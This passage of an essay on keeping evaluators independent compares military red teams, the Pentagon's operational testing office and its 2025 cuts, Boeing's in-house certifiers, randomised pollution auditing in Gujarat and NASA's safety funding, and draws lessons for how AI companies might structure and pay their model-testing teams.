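| Regional Command (South West), Afghanistan, 2011–12 | In the plans section, three levels below the commanding general | Little or none | Planning, with work on criminal networks and on wheat and poppy farming | Low |
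| 2nd Marine Aircraft Wing (Forward), Afghanistan, 2011 | Under the chief of staff | Through the chief of staff | Internal procedures, such as the use of surveillance in operations | Moderate |
| Coalition headquarters, Afghanistan, 2011–12 | Under the intelligence officer | Mostly through the intelligence officer | Ideas and wording that staff officers adopted | Low |
| NATO Alternative Analysis | No standing team, only trained staff officers inside planning groups | Through the planning group | Nothing yet | Low (expected) |

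Rega considered the team in Iraq the most effective. Major General James Amos, who commanded the wing, told the team to keep assessing how the wing operated and to speak up when something made no sense. It had 15 members, most of them experienced officers, and two colonels ran it. Because the team could go straight to Amos, it had less need to work with the rest of his staff, and Rega rated its contact with them only moderate. Amos later became head of the Marine Corps and in 2010 ordered red teams for its expeditionary forces and brigades.

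The team in the plans section had the opposite strengths. Its members met the staff barely two months before deployment, and the staff initially saw them as a threat. The team gained influence by joining planning groups while ideas were still rough and no one was attached to them. But to challenge one of the command's deeply held assumptions, the team had to raise the issue at a low level, and it then had to pass through several layers of hierarchy. Rega called this the model's greatest weakness.

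At coalition headquarters, the red team showed its reports to a small, selected group and never learned what readers did with them. It judged its success by whether staff officers began to use its ideas and phrases. That is a poor measure, since a phrase can spread through a headquarters without changing any decisions. Rega thought the NATO scheme would have been weaker still, because staff officers would learn the methods in a one-week course and apply them under pressure.

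Rega wanted to test a rival explanation, that a red team's success depends entirely on access to the commander and the commander's interest. The teams in Afghanistan had some influence without regular access, which counts against that explanation. But the ratings are Rega's personal judgements, and Rega had served on one of the teams, in the plans section of Regional Command (South West). Rega rated all four working teams effective in some respect, so there is no clear failure to compare them with. The team in Iraq was also three times the size of the one in the plans section, so its success can't be credited to access alone.

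The kind of decision the teams influenced also matters, because a study of poppy farming or surveillance flights can improve a plan without embarrassing anybody powerful. The cases suggest that a team low in the hierarchy can do such work well, but they give little reason to think such a team could overturn an assumption the commander cared about.

### Protection that outlasts a leader

The US Navy's security programme for its ballistic-missile submarines had been running for about thirty years when the Defense Science Board examined it in 2003. The programme began by looking for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might use to locate and threaten the submarines. In the mid-1980s it turned to assessing findings from the intelligence agencies, and later took on terrorist threats and security in port.

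The programme answered directly to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's management line and had the power to correct the problems it found. It also had stable and adequate funding, highly competent staff, freedom to criticise and access to the details of the submarines. It worked closely with the intelligence agencies without being subordinate to them. The Defense Science Board called these principles a major factor in the programme's long life. The Pentagon's operational test office also stands outside the services whose weapons it assesses.

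The programme had another advantage that few evaluation teams share, a second sponsor with a use for bad news. The Navy's own submarine hunters were a "shadow" customer, because a weakness in American submarines might help them find foreign ones. They were like the rival who rewards disclosure in the economic models. The programme also based its assessments on physics and operational realities, which left less room for interpretation than a judgement about an enemy's intentions. Because it had these advantages together, nobody can say how much the reporting line contributed. Three decades of funding also don't prove that the findings were unbiased, although a programme that only reassured the Navy would probably not have been funded for so long.

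The CIA's Red Cell started with a powerful patron and a much less formal position. George Tenet, then the agency's director, created it within two days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. In WORLD's *Red Cell insider*, Mark Henshaw, who spent three years in the unit, recalls that Tenet wanted ideas no other analyst would bring him and told its members to make other analysts nervous. The unit studied only terrorism for about a year, until Tenet extended its work to everything the agency covered.

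According to Henshaw, such a unit quickly becomes unpopular because its members present scenarios that specialists ruled out long ago, without consulting them. A senior leader has to protect it, or the rest of the bureaucracy will try to weaken or crush it, as Henshaw says has happened at the CIA. An unsupportive leader could sideline or close it. The Red Cell nevertheless outlasted its patron, Tenet, who left in 2004. A later history published by the CIA describes it as still at work, with some analysts from other intelligence agencies serving temporarily. However, a unit can survive for years with much less influence than it once had.

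Red teams in the US military's regional and functional commands fared worse. After the planning failures of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004 to teach planners to recognise bias and question assumptions. Gerber (2026) recounts in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* that many commands had red teams within a decade. The school closed in 2021 with no designated successor. Many commands kept groups that play the enemy but gave up the standing teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning.

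According to *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026), the Army moved its red team school's $2.5 million to other priorities. In September 2024, Army records still listed 235 positions for qualified red team members across the active Army, National Guard and Reserve, but the school that had taught them no longer existed. However, Oren also describes a new Navy organisation intended to expand red teaming.

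Oren finds that most of the remaining red teams are inside intelligence sections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had advised against this in a non-binding 2016 note, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*. The note called for red teams to be separate from intelligence staff organisationally, physically and intellectually, and for different people to approve the two groups' reports even when both studied the same problem. Otherwise, the pressures that shape intelligence analysts' conclusions would also shape the red team's.

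### Is a high reporting line enough?

In 2012 and 2013, Gerber served on the red team of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia. At the time, the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the coalition's mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team challenged both assumptions. The Afghan government fell in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

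The planners conceded that the red team's scenarios were possible but made little use of them. They had no clear process for writing a formal contingency plan without an order, no incentive to complicate their work, and no duty to show the alternatives to decision-makers. Gerber wants commanders to receive red team findings as a required part of planning, and planners to record why they reject them. Gerber is a former member of the team and chose the examples, and the team may also have raised doubts that proved mistaken. Still, the problem Gerber describes would have remained whoever the team reported to, because a reporting line to the commander lets a team deliver a warning but doesn't oblige anyone to answer it.

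Reporting to a senior leader can also hide weaknesses in a team's staffing and remit. Armed Forces Journal's *A better way to use red teams* (2012) describes a model team in a fictional "Arctic Command", drawing on ideas from several real commands. The team reports to the chief of staff, who protects it, and the commander has asked for independent analysis. But the commander gives two of the team's four funded posts to the intelligence directorate. The operations, logistics and plans directorates then supply one post each, so three of the five members come from departments whose work the team may criticise. Members who join the planning groups are not allowed to write about possible flaws in a plan.

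The article recommends this arrangement and describes the borrowed staff as a source of varied experience, which they may well be. But the reporting line does not protect a logistician who criticises the logistics directorate and expects to return to it. The Defense Science Board described the same problem for an engineer on a red team that reports to the top of a company. The engineer has worked for the chief engineer before and expects to do so again, and therefore has trouble challenging that person.

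## Control over appointments, pay and staffing

Reporting to the board does little to make testers independent if their former boss still controls their careers. Suppose an AI company has moved its evaluation lead under a board committee that receives the team's reports unedited. The head of research still chooses which testers to promote, approves their bonuses and decides whether to replace anyone who leaves. A tester who hopes to stay at the company has good reason to worry more about the head of research than about directors who meet once a quarter.

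Hiring is the least visible of these powers, because a manager who recruits agreeable or inexperienced testers never has to pressure them later. Promotions and bonuses influence testers slowly, and a manager can nearly always find an innocent reason for a small bonus. Dismissal is easier to notice, but one dismissal can make a whole team cautious.

A manager can also weaken a team by cutting its headcount, without treating anyone unfairly. The model in the earlier example breaks into a network on 5% of attempts, so a hundred attempts would almost certainly reveal that it can. If each capability tester has time for 20 attempts before launch, a team of five can make all hundred. A single tester would see no success about 36% of the time, and could then sign a reassuring report despite being skilled and completely honest.

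### Protecting jobs, pay, posts and budgets

In internal audit, the head can be removed only with the board's consent. An AI company that copied this rule would have to write it broadly, because a manager could otherwise get around it by abolishing the head's post, moving the head to other work or leaving an acting head in place for years. The company would also have to decide which staff to protect. If the rule covers only the head, a manager can still punish a tester for an unwelcome finding. Requiring the board's consent also doesn't help when the board wants the same launch as the manager.

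In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published principles under which banks should pay risk and control staff independently of the business areas they oversee. At an AI company, this would mean that no part of a tester's bonus depended on the launch date, sales or the head of product's opinion. Deciding what the bonus should depend on is harder. Paying testers for every flaw they report would encourage false alarms, while a flat salary gives them little reason to spend weeks looking for a rare ability. A company could instead recheck a sample of each tester's work and reward accuracy, whatever the results were.

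Protected posts are jobs that managers can't leave empty, lend to other projects or fill with borrowed staff. A minimum budget similarly protects money and, in AI testing, computing power. A fixed amount of computing power soon becomes too small as models take on longer tasks, so a company might set the minimum as a share of what it used to train the model. Neither kind of minimum restrains people who have the authority to change it.

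### The Pentagon's testing office

US law gives versions of several of these protections to one internal evaluator, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director's office oversees operational tests, in which ordinary troops try out a weapon under realistic conditions. The army, navy and air force run most of the tests, and the office checks that they test properly.

Congress created the office in September 1983, after several weapons had reached the troops, or come close, without adequate testing. The M16 rifle had jammed in combat in Vietnam. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, testing had revealed problems with the rifle and its ammunition, but the military rushed to issue the weapon without resolving them. A letter to the Defense Secretary from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) also cites failures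 in tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, and says the Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the testing office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) adds the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, for which the Army completed a test programme only late in development.

Under the law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent, based on fitness for the job and without regard to party. The director has no fixed term, and the president can remove the director at any time but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The director may see any Pentagon records or data he or she considers necessary and may send observers to any operational test. The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons.

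Until 1993 the law also had the director report to the Defense Secretary personally, with no review in between. Congress deleted that provision, according to the legislative history on GovInfo. A year later it gave the director the right to send views straight to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary without anyone's approval. Every January the director reports to the Secretary and Congress at the same time, and must supply an unclassified version if the report is classified. The services may comment, but if they miss the deadline the director can publish without their comments.

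The office has most influence just before full-rate production. The Pentagon first buys a small batch of a new weapon, partly for testing, in a stage called low-rate initial production. A major programme may not go beyond this stage until it has completed initial operational testing. As PolicyRisk summarises the rule, that testing can't begin until the director has approved the plans and funding in writing. Afterwards the director reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective. The Pentagon may still buy a weapon that did badly, because the report need not be favourable, but it can't easily claim that it was unaware of the problems.

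In fiscal 2024 the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approved 24 test strategies and master plans and rejected one, according to its *Executive Summary*. This 96% approval rate doesn't necessarily indicate capture, because most of the disagreement probably comes before the formal decision. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that each master plan goes through many drafts.

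### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times reported that the memorandum put the office's senior executives on leave and ended all contractor support within seven days. The office would have to wait 60 days before requesting any contractors, and the Deputy Secretary would review the request.

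The memorandum also replaced Raymond O'Toole, who had led the office in an acting role since January, with Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation. Because O'Toole was only the acting director, Hegseth could replace him without removing a Senate-confirmed official.

Sources disagree about how large the office was before the cut.

| Civilians before the cut | What the figure counts | Reduction to 30 |
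|---|---|---|
| 126 | Authorised posts, as Breaking Defense and Senator Warren's letter report from GAO's findings | 76% |
| 106 | Authorised posts that someone filled, according to Breaking Defense | 72% |
| 89 | The sum of the units in GAO's published table | 66% |
| 82 | Civilians on the staff, as a defence official told reporters in May 2025 | 63% |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists the office's authorised civilian posts by unit in a table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The posts total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 posts before the cut, 37 more than the table. The most likely explanation is that the table leaves out units that no longer exist. Military Times (2026) reports that the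 reorganisation abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defence and the other for policy and new technology. The table lists neither. This can't explain the whole gap, because the table lists 14 posts in May 2025 for a new space unit, so GAO apparently moved some old posts into the new units. Nobody has published a full reconciliation of the two counts. From either starting figure, the office lost more than 60% of its civilian posts and later recovered some of them.

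The office's oversight list shrank too. According to GAO, it held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. (Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the cut, but GAO's table lists it as the number after.) The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counted a fall from 251 to 152 in the office's own lists, which it publishes irregularly. Some removals were routine, since programmes finish testing, merge or get cancelled. In fiscal 2024, for example, the office removed 26 programmes and added 25. In other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary, but it is hard to separate those decisions from the loss of staff to do the oversight.

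Each remaining person had more to do, even with a shorter list of programmes. Before the cut, the office had between two and three programmes for each authorised civilian post, depending on whether it had 126 posts or 89. After the cut it had 173 programmes, which is almost six per post with 30 posts and nearly four with 45. These figures are rough because the posts include administrative staff.

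### What the auditors found

GAO reported in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The office lacked experts in fields such as electronic warfare, according to Military Times.

Ending contractor support also disrupted the office's access to test data, an effect the savings estimate may not have considered. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, kept the Pentagon's raw test data, and the office lost access to it for about two months when the institute's contract work stopped. The director had a legal right to all the data, but the office had relied on a contractor for access in practice. Staff also lost some of the secure rooms where they worked on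 classified programmes.

Before the cut, the office's deputy directors belonged to the Senior Executive Service, which gave them roughly the standing of a two-star general in dealings with the military services. The reorganisation abolished those posts and gave the deputies' duties to action officers on top of their existing jobs. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren, GAO found that the senior deputies had affected how relevant the services considered the office and provided continuity when directors and administrations changed. A company that protects the number of its evaluators but not their rank could lose influence in the same way.

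The action officers also feared that the services would avoid operational testing by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster way to buy weapons. In February 2026, the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such projects, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them.

GAO found a risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", but it did not confirm a case in which the smaller office had missed a defect in a weapon that reached them. Much of the evidence about risk comes from the action officers, who understand the work but also have an interest in a larger office. Still, the lack of a confirmed case after about a year is not very reassuring, because a flaw that testers miss may appear only in combat, years later.

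The findings also do not show that the remaining staff became captured. An office of 30 can judge each programme as honestly as an office of 126, but it will examine fewer programmes and notice less. People who want a weapon approved benefit from that without having to influence anyone, which is the suspicion Zacharias expressed as "No testers, no failures."

### Redundancy, speed and savings

Hegseth said in his memorandum that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon added that the change would return the office to its statutory role and place more trust in the services. In November 2025 Hegseth described the policy behind a wider reform of weapons buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this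 view, troops are also in danger when they wait years for a perfect weapon.

Some of this has support outside the administration. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary and chief weapons buyer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown and that scaling it back "might make some sense". He valued the office but called it burdensome. Zacharias conceded that the office performed many tasks the law does not mention.

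William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying in the Biden administration, disputed the claim that the office was redundant. The services have their own testers, but LaPlante thought that programme managers and builders might not say whether they had tested properly, and that a service's test centre might lack the influence to get a fault fixed. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments had found that the office's work caused no undue delay or expense. Against the claimed savings, critics cite the cost of redesigning weapons after the Pentagon has bought them. The members of Congress who signed the August 2026 letter were still asking what analysis supported the $300 million figure, so the overall saving is unclear.

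GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that in 2025 the Pentagon did not consistently analyse the likely effects of civilian staff cuts before making them, although the law requires it to. Congress also told the testing office to report on the effects of its own reorganisation within 60 days of a 2026 spending law. The report had not arrived by May 2026.

### Why the law did not stop the cuts

The law already entitled the director to "sufficient professional staff", but it set no number, so the Defense Secretary could decide that 30 was sufficient. The office advises the Secretary, who wanted faster delivery. The law protected the director much better from lower-level weapons buyers than from the Secretary.

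In December 2025 Congress required the Secretary to request a sufficient budget for the office and to give it enough money for contracts with research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. This makes a low budget request easier to challenge, but a challenge still depends on what counts as "sufficient". According to Responsible Statecraft, the administration then proposed to cut the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. Congress controls the money and can refuse the cut, but few evaluation teams in companies have an outside body with that power.

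Congress may make further changes. The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 has a section on the office's deputy directors, according to Bill Sponsor's list of its contents. The House passed the bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, and in November House and Senate negotiators were still working on a final version.

### The withdrawal of public reports

LaPlante described how the office exerted influence by publishing its annual report, which drew press coverage and the attention of Congress. On 30 July 2026 the office restricted access to 25 years of these unclassified reports. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues only after a background check.

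The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into a profile of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible, since a collection can reveal more than any single report. But POGO found that many of the files were still on the same public website on 17 August, and that the office had removed only the links to them. Anyone who knew a file's address, or found it through a search engine, could open it. A hostile intelligence service would probably manage that more easily than an ordinary voter, so removing the links seems to have reduced public scrutiny more than it protected sensitive information.

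POGO also argues that the withdrawal was illegal. One law requires the Pentagon to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report with no restrictions on circulation, and another requires it to post such reports on a public website. Amy Henninger, the director who restricted the reports, had promised at a 2025 Senate hearing to inform the public about weapons problems "to the maximum extent possible". Officials had briefly removed the reports once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but gave printed copies to news organisations.

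Responsible Statecraft describes earlier attempts to weaken the office: a failed bid in Congress to abolish it in the mid-1990s and a plan under President Biden to restrict its reports, which officials dropped after public criticism. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, said the reports had lost most of their force before the latest cuts. If Wheeler is right, the office had become less willing or able to criticise while its staff and legal powers were still intact.

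### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Civil aviation has a version of this problem, since manufacturers pay some of the people who evaluate their aircraft for the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some manufacturers to choose employees who certify designs and aircraft on its behalf. Well over a thousand people have held this role at Boeing.

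After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US House transportation committee investigated how the FAA had certified the aircraft. Its 2020 report disclosed a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the certifying employees who responded had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described cases in which certifying employees had not passed important safety information to the FAA. The survey measured perceptions, not how many approvals were wrong. Still, people who fear the consequences of reporting pressure will probably under-report it, even in their own company's survey.

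The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects for certifying work. This limits the manufacturer's power to pick weak evaluators. The act also makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large passenger aircraft to interfere with certifying work, including through threats, harassment or assigning duties that conflict with the certifying role. It protects direct communication with the FAA and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

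Boeing had started to reorganise before the law passed. In 2019 it created a central safety organisation to oversee the certifying employees and made engineers across the company report to its chief engineer instead of to the heads of business units. It later changed the management of the certifying employees again.

The act also set up an expert panel, which published its review of Boeing's safety culture in February 2024. The panel found that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly through salaries and furlough ranking, the order in which employees would lose work in a downturn. Retaliation through the ranking is harder to detect than a supervisor's threat, which would be illegal and which the engineer would witness. An engineer ranked low among several hundred may not find out until a downturn comes.

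Formal protection did not end direct pressure either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the certifying unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The FAA may have learned of the case because reporting had improved.

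The FAA has nevertheless returned some responsibility to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed the company's authority to use in-house certifiers for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and FAA inspectors were to issue them in alternate weeks so that the two could be compared. This arrangement resembles a back-check because a sudden difference between Boeing's weeks and the FAA's would be visible.

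### Shares in the company under test

Employees of AI developers often receive part of their pay in shares or rights to shares. An evaluator paid this way gains from a successful launch, even if no manager mentions it. Suppose a tester in the fictional company holds shares worth $2 million, and the share price would rise 5% after an on-time launch and fall 5% after a two-month delay. The tester's report could then make a $200,000 difference to their own wealth.

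In the earlier model of a tester who finds a flaw, this loss is a second reason not to report, alongside the sponsor's retaliation. With a 20% chance of discovery, the reasons to report came to 11 and the retaliation to 10, so the tester reported. If reporting also lowers the value of the tester's shares by 2, the reasons against reporting total 12 and the tester hides the flaw. Shares could also bias testers who would never knowingly hide anything.

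Owning shares can also give an evaluator a reason to find a hidden flaw before it causes a scandal and ruins the share price. This incentive is strongest when the harm would be large, would come soon and would be easy to trace to the model. It is weak when the harm falls on outsiders who can't make the company pay. It is also limited because a shareholder can't lose more than the shares are worth, however much damage the model does.

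Vesting rules determine when an employee fully owns the shares, commonly in stages over about four years. Longer vesting keeps evaluators exposed to the later consequences of a bad approval, because they can't sell straight after launch. It also means they lose more if they are fired. A tester with $1.5 million in unvested shares may lose all of them, which gives a displeased sponsor much more power than control over a yearly bonus would. A company could reduce this power by letting the shares vest at once if it dismisses an evaluator without the board's consent.

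An employer may be able to cancel even vested equity. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed the company to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who would not sign an agreement not to criticise it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it dropped the terms. A company whose shares are not publicly traded may also control when staff can sell their shares and which staff can sell.

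Recusal, which means stepping aside from a particular evaluation, works for a conflict of interest that most of the team doesn't share. A tester who helped to build the model, or who owns far more shares than the rest of the team, can leave that evaluation to a colleague. Recusal can't solve a conflict that everyone shares. If all twelve members of the fictional team own stock, any colleague who took over would have the same conflict.

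For outside auditors, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A developer could go further with its own evaluators by paying them in cash, or in a fund that holds many companies' shares, which would remove most of the direct link between a launch and an evaluator's wealth. But when the developer's share price is rising quickly, evaluators paid in cash would see colleagues in research gain much more. The best evaluators might then move to the teams that build the models, unless the company paid them enough to make up for the shares they gave up.

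## Assigning and paying for work when several sponsors compete

Evaluators with secure jobs and fixed salaries can still depend on sponsors if their team has to win its work from them. In the fictional AI company, the board committee could protect all twelve team members from dismissal, but the heads of product, research and the safety framework might still decide which evaluations to request and pay for. If the team disappointed them, its members could keep their jobs but have nothing important to test.

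### Four ways to commission an evaluation

In the simplest arrangement, each sponsor pays the evaluation team for the work it wants. A company with several evaluation teams can also let sponsors choose among them. Alternatively, a central office can collect requests and decide who does what. Or every unit can pay a fixed levy, such as 1% of its budget, into a pool that funds evaluation whether or not the unit asks for any.

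| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who can withdraw the money | Who settles conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sponsor buys evaluations | The sponsor who pays | That sponsor, after any report | The team's manager, who will tend to put the biggest customer first |
| Sponsors choose among teams | The sponsor, with the team it picks | The sponsor, by picking another team next time | Often nobody, until two teams' reports contradict each other |
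| A central office assigns the work | The central office, after hearing the sponsors | Whoever funds the central office | The central office |
| Every unit pays a fixed levy | Whoever governs the pool | No single unit, until the levy comes up for renewal | Whoever governs the pool, under rules it still has to write |

A company may need both a levy and a central office. The levy stops a sponsor from withdrawing money after an unwelcome report, but someone still has to decide whose request goes first. A central office can do that, but sponsors can still underfund it if its budget depends on what they agree to give each year.

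Suppose the head of research pays for 70% of the fictional team of 12, and so controls about eight posts, as many as there are capability and alignment testers. If that funding stopped, the company might be left with only the lead and three security red teamers. Everyone on the team can work this out, so the head of research can influence them without ever making a threat.

Under a levy, the research unit might still supply 70% of the money, because it has the largest budget, but it could no longer withhold its contribution. The power to withhold money threatens the evaluation team's independence more than the size of a unit's share does. The units regain that power whenever the levy comes up for renewal, so the board would do better to fix the rate for several years than to let them renegotiate it annually.

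### Shopping for a pass

Suppose a company has five evaluation teams, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing an unsafe model by mistake. If the company picks one team at random, the unsafe model passes 20% of the time. If the sponsor can try all five teams and use the most convenient report, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With only two teams, the chance is 36%.

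Each team in this example is honest, free of capture, and right four times out of five. The bias comes entirely from the sponsor's choice among their reports. An investigator who looked only at the team that passed the model would find an ordinary mistake.

Real teams share tools and assumptions, so their errors are not independent. If all five always made the same mistakes, shopping would leave the chance at 20%. But shopping can also raise the 20% itself, because when sponsors return to the teams that gave them a pass, lenient teams grow and strict ones lose work.

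A company could require sponsors to register every evaluation before it begins and to disclose every result. The board would then see, on average, one pass and four fails. A sponsor could still ask each team informally what it expects to find. A sponsor can also shop for a good result with only one team. If it can demand retests until one comes out well, it has the same 67% chance of getting a pass within five independent attempts.

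### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on assignment and payment comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit, for which an auditor visits three times to measure emissions. The regulator could disqualify auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

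Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. From all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, they randomly chose 233 for the new rules. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor had been there.

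In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particles in smoke, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% of the reported readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 59% of the plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

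Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Nine firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted better auditors. When the researchers also allowed for each plant's true pollution, the same-firm difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 14%.

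The plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap. Capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

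Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against extreme violations. It gave a closure warning or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to have consequences. An AI company that reformed its evaluations but never delayed a launch because of their results could not expect its developers to respond the same way.

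### Which part of the package worked?

Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole package. Duflo and colleagues considered their sample too small to test the parts separately. Testing every combination of these three parts and a fourth, accuracy pay, would have taken up to 16 groups of about 30 plants each.

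The parts also support one another, so their effects may not simply add up. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings, or a plant could pay a bribe on the side. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, which would work against the back-checks. Random assignment at the old fee would have left auditors without enough money to do the work.

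The researchers found two pieces of weak evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new rules. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But all the plants under the new rules entered this stage at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have caused the jump. At plants under the old rules, auditors also reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, which suggests that the prospect of being caught matters by itself.

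An AI company that copied only the central pool would therefore be using a design the experiment never tested. It would also have far fewer evaluators to assign at random than Gujarat, where 34 audit firms were working in the second year. Back-checks may be easier in AI, because a company can save an exact copy of the model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But a second tester who repeats the first one's weak prompts will get the same low score, so back-checkers need to be free to choose other prompts and tools.

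Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warned that the gains might fade after two years if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Safety staff for sale at NASA

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's organisation and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

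The shuttle programme bought safety services from safety offices at NASA's field centres, and its budget determined how much it could buy. The board objected that programmes were sustaining "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". Safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, so they could either accept the programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information. The board found that the safety representatives at meetings about the foam strike were largely silent.

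NASA had known for years that its safety offices depended on projects for money. It created a safety office at headquarters after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) found that the field centres' safety offices still got over 90% of their budgets from the projects they oversaw and the headquarters offices above those projects. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, safety officials had to negotiate with projects over funding. The Johnson Space Center's safety director complained that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity". Officials there said that the space station's project office had significantly underfunded safety work and then refused a request for more money.

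GAO found no case in which this funding had made safety oversight less effective, but recommended that the headquarters safety office control the budget. NASA refused, and had still not centralised the money when Columbia was lost. Central funding might not have saved the crew. The board also blamed schedule pressure, staff cuts and a long run of flights that had survived foam strikes. Those flights might have falsely reassured safety staff even if they had controlled their own money, though they could at least have paid for a test.

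The board proposed a technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements, be the only body able to waive them, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Waivers mattered because NASA had already granted them for 3,233 of the 4,222 listed items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew.

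The board based part of its case on other organisations that separate technical decisions from programme management. One was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets and budgets probably differed too, so the checks may explain only part of the difference.

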